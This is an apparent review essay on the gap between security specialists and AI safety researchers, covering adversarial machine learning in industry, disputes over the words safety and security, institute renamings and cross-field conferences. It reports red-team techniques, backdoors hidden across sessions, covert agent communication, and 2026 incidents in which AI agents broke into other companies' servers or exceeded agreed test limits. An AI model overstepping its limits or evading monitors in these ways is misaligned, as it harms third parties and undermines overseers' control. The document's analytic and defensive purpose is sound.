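The study by Apruzzese and colleagues grew out of an objection from industry. At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, some industry participants kept saying that "real attackers guess" and did not seem worried by the large academic literature on attacks.

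The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority resembled nothing in the training data. The researchers studied a few of the others and found simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo, that had been known for decades.

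This evidence has a gap because the sample contained pages about which the detector was uncertain. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the experts might never see it. At the end of their conference presentation, the researchers answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" found that much research tested simpler systems than companies use. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 78 considered only deep learning. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few cases reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The sender gets no immediate feedback.

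Researchers often measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

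Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence is still useful if it works only against poorly informed attackers, because such attackers are more common. Claiming that such a defence is secure conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. Their conclusion is reasonable advice for a company deciding what to buy this year, provided the company is ready to replace the defence when attackers learn how it works.

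Later work mostly supports the practitioners. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods and sometimes worked better. One model that accepts images usually refused forbidden requests typed as text but often complied when the same requests appeared in an image. In another operation, the team combined several handwritten prompt injections with ordinary code execution to extract private user data. These results show what works against commercial products, which seldom give outsiders the access that gradient methods need, but they are weaker evidence of what criminals do.

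Some researchers have also tested whether published attacks work outside the laboratory. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it found the attacks less effective against commercial cloud services. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

The 2023 finding has since become a standard citation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh the protection they give network intrusion detectors. The paper reports no new search for attackers who use gradients, so the finding is not much better supported than it was in 2023.

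### Why companies leave their models undefended

Attackers have succeeded against machine-learning systems. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases. Attackers fed false data to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would flag harmless files, and others got past face recognition at the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate customers.

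To learn why companies still do so little, the researchers interviewed 21 people who build machine-learning systems, mostly data scientists and engineers. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing website, without mentioning security, so that people interested in it would not be more likely to volunteer. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

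Some interviewees considered security a separate profession. One described his company's security team and his own as living in "two different sets of worlds". Another said that a bank cared so much about accuracy that the security staff, not the model builders, would have to adapt. Others said they had no time for security. Often nobody was responsible for protecting the models, so an engineer could assume that the security team did it when that team protected only the network.

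Several teams already tried to make their models fail. One interviewee offered colleagues a treat if they could break his model. But such testers mostly looked for odd inputs, such as negative numbers or complicated sentences, rather than inputs designed to deceive the model. Another interviewee thought that an attacker would have to get inside his company's systems to create an adversarial example, but his company let outsiders query its model, and that access can be enough to create one.

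The exception was a defence contractor who worked with specialists in both security and machine learning and said his team saw such attacks all the time. The others may have faced fewer attackers or failed to notice them. None of the 21 interviewees monitored models for attacks, so most could not have known whether they had been attacked.

Reluctance to trade accuracy for protection is understandable. In *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022), an ordinary image classifier was right on 93% of unaltered pictures and 2% of attacked ones. Training it on attacked pictures raised its accuracy on those to 52% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 83%. A company that receives few hostile pictures would lose accuracy on almost everything it processes and still misclassify about half of the attacked pictures.

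The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because freelancers on one website are not typical of the industry. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to compare professions. People who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant association with concern.

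That fits the interviews, but the survey is too small to be strong evidence. It had 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which leaves two people for comparison. The published results also contradict each other on whether concern was associated with studying privacy or with working in it.

The two sides also worry about different attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which researchers concentrated on evasion, meaning inputs that fool a finished model, while practitioners worried most about corrupted training data and stolen models. It adds that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. Practitioners may therefore underestimate their own risk, even if they are right about which attacks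 researchers neglect.

### Security staff and AI safety researchers

People who defend company networks have other complaints about AI. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 staff from security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems and respond to intrusions. The interviewees came from 17 organisations, mostly in western Europe, and all had used language models. Many felt economic pressure to adopt them, and one said there was "no turning back now". All but one distrusted the companies that provide the models, although 19 used commercial cloud versions at work.

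The interviewees' greatest concern was that colleagues would stop checking the tools' answers. A manager described how someone skips a review because the model has been reliable, then skips it again, until the model makes decisions that nobody has approved. A security team can recover from a false alarm more easily than from a missed intrusion, so most interviewees wanted the tools to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and to leave the final decision to a person. Alignment researchers have a related reason to worry, because a misaligned model could exploit careless reviewers.

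The interviewees mostly blamed failures on poor data or human carelessness rather than the model. One security chief said a technical system has no bias unless somebody puts it there. Thurner and colleagues caution that the interviewees are experts in security, not language models, and may have misjudged the causes. Alignment researchers start from the observation that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, which OpenAI's account of its agents learning to exploit scoring errors supports.

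The study does not show whether security staff doubt the more extreme risks, because participants rated only five risks: invented answers, bias, declining performance, overreliance and leaked data. None of these involves a model with aims of its own. Without being asked, participants repeatedly raised prompt injection and corrupted training data, which are attacks by people. Their work is to deal with current intrusions, and one security chief said attacks had hardly changed in five to ten years. Someone with that experience could reasonably be slow to accept predictions of an entirely new kind of intruder.

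Direct criticism between the two groups comes mainly from individuals, who may not be typical. The forum writer lc demands working exploits from alignment researchers, while Nate Soares advises against creating a hostile system, which implies that security work on a finished one comes too late.

Much of the disagreement is about priorities. Suppose an AI company can spare one engineer for a month. A security manager might ask her to strengthen staff logins, because thieves try stolen passwords every day. A safety researcher might ask her to build a monitor for agents that deceive their overseers, because it will be too late to start once such an agent exists. Both would have reason to support strict limits on outgoing connections, which hinder a thief copying a model's weights as well as an agent trying to leave its test environment.

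Outsiders seldom see how companies settle such choices. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gives one example, the advice not to stop a test after the June alarm, but does not show how often security staff ask for a delay and are overruled. The people Mink and colleagues interviewed were more open about the pressure. One, who did not work at a leading AI company, said project schedules were so short that they left no time or energy for defences.

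### Disagreements that improved the work

Evtimov and colleagues brought together specialists in AI safety, machine-learning theory, large-scale reliability and systems security to study deployed products. They found that when one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models processed it anyway, and their strange behaviour gave an attacker useful information. Improving each model's accuracy separately would not have fixed this.

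They also noticed that physical objects designed to fool a vision system worked unreliably on video, with the system's output close to what the attacker wanted in some frames and far from it in others. They suggested treating such flickering as a sign of an attack. The idea depends on knowing how neural networks respond to video and on the security habit of making an attack harder without expecting to prevent it. An attacker who knew about the check would have to fool the system consistently from frame to frame.

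Microsoft's red team changed in the other direction. It began in 2018 with conventional security flaws and attacks on older kinds of machine learning, and later took on harmful content such as encouragement of self-harm. Its threat models now include ordinary users who encounter a failure by accident as well as malicious ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore cover cases that a strict security definition would leave out, but they keep the requirement to state who is involved, which weakness matters and what harm follows. Their definition of safety still mainly concerns what current products say, and would not satisfy researchers worried about systems that act against their developers.

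The two groups have also tested each other's assumptions about models with public weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so some researchers tried to train models that would resist retraining for harmful purposes. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini described helping students attack these models with lessons from a decade of work on adversarial examples, though they had to develop different techniques. The students showed that the models could still learn what their designers had tried to prevent.

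The host, Nathan Labenz, had earlier devoted an episode to one of these defences. He said that many AI safety advocates value open models and fear concentrated power, as Carlini does, but doubt that anyone can make very capable models safe enough for a release that cannot be undone. He attributed that doubt partly to Carlini's results.

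## The words AI safety and AI security

Security specialists and AI safety researchers also disagree about the names of their fields. Safety usually refers to protection against accidents, and security to protection against attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a message that may change on its way to the recipient. Suppose the message is the number 4172, and the sender adds a checksum, the sum of its digits, which is 14. If noise turns the message into 4182, the digits add up to 15 and the recipient notices the error. But an attacker who changes the message to 9172 can work out the new sum, 19, and send that too. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

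The example shows why accidents and attacks call for different tools. The two are harder to tell apart in AI systems, because the same bad output can come from either, and because an agent can, without being prompted, do something a court would call an attack if a person did it.

### Competing definitions

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Their definition of safety includes the most extreme risks, such as a very capable system pursuing the wrong goals.

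Rescorla's test is whether anyone involved is malicious, including the company that provides the model, its customers, and whoever supplies the training data or the web pages that the model reads. Under this test, a company that deliberately built a chatbot to mislead its customers would be a security problem. This case fits neither definition from Lin and colleagues well, because the harm is intended but nobody has attacked the system.

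A lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company proposed another scheme in a forum post, *For Policy's Sake*. In this scheme, safety means protecting people from AI, and security means protecting AI from malicious people. The lawyer asked engineers to correct the scheme but mostly received advice on writing forum posts.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Huang, 2024), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, starts from the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody corrupts the data or the system) and availability (the system works when people need it). Safety, in Huang's account, covers human well-being, ethics and social values. Huang counts a model that inadvertently reveals private data as a security problem, even though there may be no attacker.

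Other writers use "safety" broadly. Lin and colleagues trace this to the mid-2000s, when the people discussing superintelligent machines used the word to mean protecting humanity from them. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 counts preventing the use of AI "for nefarious purposes" as safety, and limits security to resisting technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks.

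Polish *bezpieczeństwo*, German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* can each mean either safety or security. A Polish news report, TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, uses *bezpieczeństwo* in the name of the UK's AI Security Institute, and the same word would have worked equally well in its old name, the AI Safety Institute. Polish also has more specific terms, such as *cyberbezpieczeństwo* for cybersecurity.

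### Five cases

The table applies three of the schemes to five cases. Some entries extend a definition to a case that its author did not discuss.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Rescorla | *For Policy's Sake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice | Safety | Safety, unless someone made the advice bad on purpose | Safety |
| A user gets weapon instructions with a jailbreak | Security | Security | Security by its examples, safety by its definition |
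| A thief breaks in and copies a model's weights | Security | Ordinary computer security, not specific to AI | Security |
| A prompt injection makes an assistant leak a user's email | Security | Security | Security by its cause, safety by who suffers |
| An agent breaks into a server unasked | Safety | Safety | Safety by its definition, security by a similar example |

Bad medical advice from an AI can be a safety problem or a security problem, depending on where it came from. In 2024 a Google search feature suggested that people eat rocks. Rescorla treats this as an innocent error but points out that a malicious provider could give such answers on purpose. An outsider could also corrupt the training data. The patient would see the same answer in each case, and the facts needed to choose the right label may take months to establish. Sometimes there is no clear fact to find, as when a company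 tunes a chatbot to keep people talking and ignores evidence that this harms some of them.

The lawyer lists preventing the jailbreak as security, although the people who need protection are the weapon's possible victims. The *International AI Safety Report* would call it safety. Lin and colleagues also classify training a model to refuse as safety work. If the model gives the instructions to someone who simply asks, the safety work has failed, and if the person has to trick the model to get them, security has failed too.

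If a user downloads a model with public weights from which somebody has already removed the refusals, he doesn't need a jailbreak. Rescorla would still call this a security problem because the user is malicious, but it is hard to say what he has attacked. Under the lawyer's definition it is a safety problem.

Theft of model weights is the least disputed part of AI security, but Rescorla excludes ordinary break-ins because any company with secrets on a connected computer faces them. He includes distillation, in which someone queries a model many times and trains another model on the answers. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, puts protecting the weights from theft at the centre of the field. A manager who used Rescorla's narrower definition might fund defences against distillation and leave server security to someone else.

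Under all the schemes, the email leak can count as a security problem when an attacker is involved. If the assistant sends the same email to the wrong person by mistake, Rescorla would call it a safety problem, as would Lin and colleagues, but Huang would still call it a security problem.

The agent that breaks into a server is the hardest case to classify as safety or security. Rescorla's list of parties does not include the model, so the model cannot be the malicious party. Lin and colleagues name hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders as possible adversaries, and put misaligned goals under safety. The lawyer's main question, whether a system will harm people "unintentionally or intentionally", also suggests that the case belongs under safety, but the post lists stopping agents from copying themselves out of a system as security.

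Hugging Face could not have used any of these definitions while it was responding to the intrusion, because it shut out the intruders a week before OpenAI found evidence that they were OpenAI's own agents. By Lin and colleagues' definition, the incident would have looked like a security problem for that week and a safety problem afterwards, although what had happened on the servers was the same.

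### The renaming of the UK and US institutes

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

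Security here mostly means national security and protection from crime. This differs from the academic definitions, since a researcher can measure whether a model would help a terrorist without anyone attacking the model. Only weeks earlier, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government had supported, had instead classed such misuse under safety.

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department dealt with bias and discrimination. He kept one subject that the new name might seem to exclude, the possibility that danger will come "from the models themselves" and not only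 from people who misuse them.

The institute did keep that work. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes a letter the institute sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026. The institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said that it saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, so the word "safety" has returned to government announcements.

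How much the institute gave up depends on whether its new remit is compared with its actual work or its original promise. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the 2023 mandate to explore all the risks. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* is less accurate, since the new remit also included biological weapons and fraud.

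The UK's AI Security Institute planned to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, feared that officials would use the language of security to approve military AI systems after superficial checks (Khlaaf, 2025). She also wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the AI Security Institute.

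Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more relaxed about the renaming. MacKenzie quotes him in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* as saying that the institute's name could change as long as its work continued.

The US name change came after Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 on possible job cuts at the AI Safety Institute, which the government had not confirmed. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan to keep "safety" in the name. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security".

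The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre many of the old institute's tasks. The centre would make voluntary agreements with AI companies, test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and examine rival countries' systems for backdoors. The old institute had worked with other countries on reducing risks, but the centre would instead represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The statement uses "safety" only in the old institute's name.

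In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the core mission, and FedScoop also reported that the core responsibilities remained. Critics focused on priorities. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) accept in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that security work is easier to measure, but they think it may be narrow, while "safety" also commits a government to addressing long-term and catastrophic risks. Both sides have a point, since the testing continued but the international work did change.

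The US body's name has since changed again. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (November 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Budgets, responsibility and research

The difference in funding between the two institutes is weak evidence about the effect of names, because the two governments also disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Dropping "safety" from the British institute's name did not stop the government from promising it another £120 million in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the package as funding for "artificial intelligence safety", while the Treasury listed its spending on these risks under the heading "AI Security".

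A heading can still affect who gets funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for biosecurity under "AI Security" and elsewhere describes £10 million a year for studying AI's effect on jobs. Someone who studies bias would struggle to get money from a security budget, and Kyle had already assigned bias research to other programmes.

Inside a company, whether a problem is called safety or security can determine who has to act on it. Suppose the safety team trains and tests the models and the security team guards the network. When an agent breaks into a server, the safety team may see an intrusion and the security team may see a badly behaved model, so each could reasonably expect the other to take charge. Mink and colleagues found a similar gap among the engineers they interviewed.

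Legal duties can widen the gap between safety and security. *For Policy's Sake*, written by a lawyer, reads the EU's AI Act as covering security mainly in its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and safety in its articles on transparency and human oversight. It criticizes regulators for often merging the two, and says they may then treat adversarial testing as a matter for security staff even when its purpose is to protect the public.

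Researchers can misunderstand each other in the same way. One researcher may call a diagnostic model "robust" because it still works on blurred X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital, while another uses the word to mean that the model withstands images altered to deceive it. The first could test a thousand ordinary X-rays and correctly report that the model is robust by her definition, but a security specialist would learn almost nothing from the result. "Red teaming", whose meaning has also widened, causes even more confusion. Lin and colleagues cite work by Qi and others, who found that some researchers treat resistance to attack as part of AI safety, while others treat safety and security as separate fields or rank one above the other.

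### Whether to sharpen the boundary or blur it

Lin and colleagues want more precise terms so that funders, regulators and researchers know which problem they are funding or trying to solve. Separate words also help people notice conflicts between the two goals. Training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users, and publishing how it works helps engineers debug it but may also help attackers. A company that reports one combined "safety" score can hide a loss on one goal behind a gain on the other.

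Rescorla traces accidental and deliberate failures to the same unpredictability in the models, which supports blurring the boundary between AI safety and AI security. For both kinds of failure, he recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. For example, requiring the user's approval before an email assistant sends anything guards against both. One team would probably build this control better than two teams that each built half of it.

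Safety measures also need protection from attackers. An emergency shutdown does little good if an intruder can disable it, and since the incidents of 2026 engineers have had to consider whether the agent itself might disable it. Lin and colleagues accept much of this. They want separate definitions but joint teams, monitoring and incident response, so the practical dispute is smaller than it appears from the argument over words.

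Distinguishing safety from security matters most when someone makes a claim or designs a test, because resistance to accidents and resistance to attackers need different evidence. The distinction matters less during an emergency, when the first job is to stop the damage and the cause may be unknown. Even so, the two terms don't fully describe an agent that breaks into a system without being told to. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack would learn more from knowing that OpenAI started the agents, nobody told them to break in, OpenAI's controls failed to contain them, and the attack hit another company's servers than from either label.

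## Conferences, institutes and training programmes that connect the two fields

Security specialists and AI safety researchers increasingly attend the same meetings, and some work for the same employers. The programmes and attendance figures of these meetings are easy to find. There is less evidence that the meetings change anyone's work, and much of it concerns people who already belonged to both fields.

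### Academic meetings

The oldest of these meetings is AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, where the 2011 paper *Adversarial Machine Learning* began as a talk. Security researchers run it alongside ACM CCS, a leading security conference. The call for papers for the 18th workshop, in 2025, had one line on AI safety, "Safety and ethical issues of Generative AI". The call for the 19th, held in The Hague on 15 November 2026, has a separate safety heading with ten topics, including deceptive alignment, sandbagging, the containment of autonomous agents and ways for people to supervise systems at scale.

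The workshop had 24 papers in 2025 and 39 in 2026, but the new heading doesn't seem to have brought in many alignment researchers. The two prize-winning papers of 2026 and the two runners-up came from universities and security companies. More than 100 people reviewed submissions, including staff of Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind, but none listed Redwood Research, METR or FAR.AI as an affiliation. One runner-up was close to those organisations' concerns, though. ScopeBench, by staff of the security company Dreadnode, tests whether agents under pressure to reach a goal stay within the agreed limits of a security exercise. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had exceeded such limits that year.

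The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) held its fourth edition in Munich in March 2026. The organisers said in the announcement of the third edition that they wanted to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". The topics in the IEEE notice for 2026 range from attacks and defences to privacy and fairness, so alignment is at most a small part of the programme.

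Some of the work would nevertheless suit an alignment workshop. SaTML's *Program* (2026) includes a paper by three Microsoft researchers, one of whom, Sahar Abdelnabi, had also worked on the LLMail-Inject contest. They showed that a language model can hide information in its output and recover it when that output comes back as input. This contradicts the usual assumption that a model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless a developer stores it. They used this method to build a backdoor that activates only after a series of interactions has met hidden conditions. They also discussed whether agents could use it to communicate covertly or cheat on benchmarks. They distinguished what a developer can induce today from the more speculative possibility that models will learn to do this unprompted.

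SaTML also hosts competitions. The *Call for Participation* (2025), which the Association for Computational Linguistics circulated, invited teams to remove backdoors from language models without making them worse at ordinary tasks. This is a practical version of the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues proved unsolvable in the general case. A team can win by removing the backdoors that the organisers planted, so a win is little evidence that its method would work on a backdoor designed by a cryptographer.

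Security researchers also publish at machine-learning conferences. CISPA (2026), a German security research centre, announced 16 papers at ICML, one of the largest such conferences. Computational linguists have a *Special Interest Group for Security*, whose first workshop on the security of language models, in 2025, produced 16 papers. These figures don't show how many of the papers had authors from both fields.

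The most thoroughly mixed programme was at a new annual conference at Stanford University in June 2026. In Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026), the organisers describe it as a meeting of academics and industry practitioners. The cryptographer Dan Boneh opened it, and most of the first two days concerned prompt injection, attacks on agents and the automatic discovery of software flaws. On the third morning, according to the programme from Stanford Security Lab (2026), the subject was safety:

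- Giles Edkins and Joe Needham of MATS, the AI safety training programme, spoke about evidence that language models often know when someone is evaluating them.
- Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, presented new findings on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.
- Jerry Wei of Anthropic spoke about deployable defences against jailbreaks.

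The talk by Edkins and Needham matters to alignment researchers and security engineers because neither group can rely on a test that the model has recognised as a test.

### Hackers, officials and alignment researchers

In 2018, Sven Cattell founded the AI Village, a section of the DEF CON hacker conference for people who want to attack machine-learning systems. He has a doctorate in pure mathematics and used to build malware-detection models. AI Village describes its members as hackers and data scientists and says it wants more people with a "hacker mindset" to assess machine-learning systems. It ran the 2023 public red-teaming event.

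AI Village's 2026 programme was broader, listing 34 posters, 12 sessions on the main DEF CON stages, six fireside chats and two competitions. On the keynote panel, Bruce Schneier and security leaders from Anthropic and Google debated which rules help defenders and which help attackers. The poster session, a format common at academic conferences, was new to the village. Presenters had to stand beside their work and answer questions for as long as visitors had them.

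One of those posters, on ways that agents fail, is a good example of joint work. Vincent Abruzzo, who also worked on ScopeBench at Dreadnode, wrote it with Greg Kocher, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Nanda and Conmy are best known for studying how language models work internally, a branch of alignment research. Another poster, by Rita Sabri, measured how often people approve an agent's actions without properly checking them. The interviews by Thurner and colleagues showed that security managers and alignment researchers both fear such approvals.

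Two AI safety organisations, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants, and ERA, which runs research fellowships, organised the AI Security Forum's meeting of about 200 people in Las Vegas, held alongside DEF CON in August 2025. According to AI Security Forum (2025), the themes included the theft of model weights, hardware that could help verify agreements, and AI as an insider risk. Speakers included staff from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle and RAND, a policy research organisation.

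Two of the speakers took nearly opposite positions. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, argued that securing agents is not fundamentally different from earlier problems such as malware and ransomware. Nobody found a perfect solution to those, but defenders combined many partial measures until the risk was acceptable. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that AI agents that conspire against their developer pose a structurally different problem that will need novel solutions. Both may be right, since Saxe was mainly concerned with agents that read hostile data and Shlegeris with hostile agents. But a company that accepted only Saxe's argument might hire more security engineers and leave out the AI control research that Shlegeris wants.

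The forum aims its Washington meetings at government. AI Security Forum (2026) reports that about 150 people attended the first one in 2025, including staff of the leading AI companies and of the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State. AI Security Forum's *DC Speakers* lists two members of Congress and NVIDIA's chief security officer. Participants attended workshops on protecting model weights, protecting AI hardware, and cooperation between government and industry. The organisers scheduled a second meeting for June 2026. They describe who came and what they discussed, but not whether any agency or company acted differently as a result.

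FAR.AI invites security speakers to meetings that are mainly for alignment researchers, as when Carlini spoke in Vienna. FAR.AI's *News* page lists attendance of over 150 in Singapore in 2025, over 300 in San Diego in December 2025 and over 200 in London in March 2026. The San Diego programme included cybersecurity alongside interpretability and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

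FAR.AI also runs ControlConf with Redwood Research, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped host the first in London in 2025. About 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended the second in April 2026. AI control borrows more directly from security than most alignment research does, because it treats the model as a possible insider threat, so security and AI safety researchers probably have the most to discuss at this conference.

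### Government institutes and testing firms

The British and American government institutes employ people whose work belongs to both fields. The UK's AI Security Institute studies both loss of control and cyberattacks, and has a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. It also builds tools that outsiders use. Many tests of hacking ability are puzzles that require only one skill and often have published solutions. Daisy Newbold-Harrop, who works on the team, told the Las Vegas forum about an open-source extension to the institute's Inspect framework that instead lets testers run a model against a realistic network of virtual machines. The forum also offered a workshop on building such tests with Inspect.

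There is little evidence about who works at the institutes. Forum programmes name individual employees, such as the cybersecurity researcher Philippos Giavridis in the UK, but a few speakers' names can't show how many staff came from security or whether they share projects with alignment researchers. There is even less evidence about staff at the smaller American centre, though both institutes attacked some versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

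In February 2026, FAR.AI announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to lead a group that will write threat models and benchmarks for the risk of AI helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The work will support the EU's AI Act.

FAR.AI also tests companies' models and publishes the results, which a contractor for one of those companies might not be free to do. In July 2026 it tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It could not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it got past those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 per model. FAR.AI published the results with a proposed minimum standard made up only of defences that some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily call it impractical.

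FAR.AI isn't wholly independent of the companies it ranks. Its funders include the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The connection is indirect, and one of the models that broke was made by Google, a founding member of the association. Even so, FAR.AI's funding and rankings deserve scrutiny together.

Dan Lahav co-wrote a RAND report on protecting model weights, then founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to improve security at AI companies. He spoke about both the report and the firm in Las Vegas. People who want to connect the fields hope for careers like his. Some AI companies pay specialist firms to build test environments, and Irregular supplied the environment from which Anthropic's models reached three real organisations.

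In a conventional penetration test, a human tester might have noticed the two companies' misunderstanding about internet access and stopped to ask. In this case, one organisation supplied the environment, another supplied the model, and the model selected the targets. A single attempt to reach an outside address before each run would have shown that the connection was open.

Contracting out was not the only cause of such failures in 2026, since OpenAI and the UK institute had incidents of their own. But a contractor adds another boundary where each side can assume the other has checked, and the customer may see less of what happens. Anthropic's new security rule for suppliers addresses the right problem.

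### Ways into the field

80,000 Hours suggests that security professionals attend the AI Security Forum, take a week-long AI security bootcamp, or apply for a research fellowship such as the one run by Heron, which advises people with security careers. For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours suggests applying to technical fellowships such as MATS or working with a leading academic group.

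MATS pairs its participants with established researchers. It lists Nicholas Carlini as a mentor for red teaming and for model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. A participant could learn from him how to attack a defence. Edkins and Needham, both from the programme, gave a talk to a security audience at Stanford.

It is less clear whether the programmes supply the people the field lacks. Abbey Chaver of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) surveyed the field in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* and found the greatest need for mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security. She also wants people who know machine-learning infrastructure and hardware, and people who can write technical standards. A short fellowship can teach experienced security engineers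 about AI, but it can't give recent graduates comparable security experience.

Public attack competitions attract a wider range of people because entrants need no job or degree. Prizes and permission to attack real defences have drawn hundreds of people to the contests run by Nasr and colleagues, Microsoft and Anthropic. At the Stanford conference, Xiaohan Fu of Gray Swan, an AI security company, presented lessons from another large public prompt injection contest. Organisers get attacks their own staff would not have thought of, and participants get a record of successful attacks to show employers.

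In 2026 the AI Village tried another format in its HalCTF competition. Teams of up to five each built an autonomous agent to attack isolated targets that team members could not access directly. All the agents ran their models through a central service, so a team could not win by buying more computing power. Contestants in such an event learn to build attacking agents as well as to write prompts.

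These contests mostly train people to find weaknesses, which may not be where the shortage is. Chaver considers red teaming and tests of hacking ability important but relatively well supplied with money and people. Her shortlist of neglected problems consists mainly of defensive engineering:

- keeping model weights and algorithms from theft or tampering
- controlling who may use dangerous abilities
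- verifying securely what AI hardware is being used for
- getting useful work from AI systems that their developers don't trust
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs outside its developer's control.

A contest in detecting rogue deployments, for example, would be harder to run than a jailbreak contest, because a defence has to work continuously and the organisers have to supply realistic attackers.

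Funders have begun to pay for this work. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people changing careers and to organisations that want to run security workshops, and has asked for proposals for new organisations and large projects. 80,000 Hours also lists the British government's research agency ARIA as a funder, along with newer programmes that support founders. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, although that money covers its alignment research and events as well as its red teaming.

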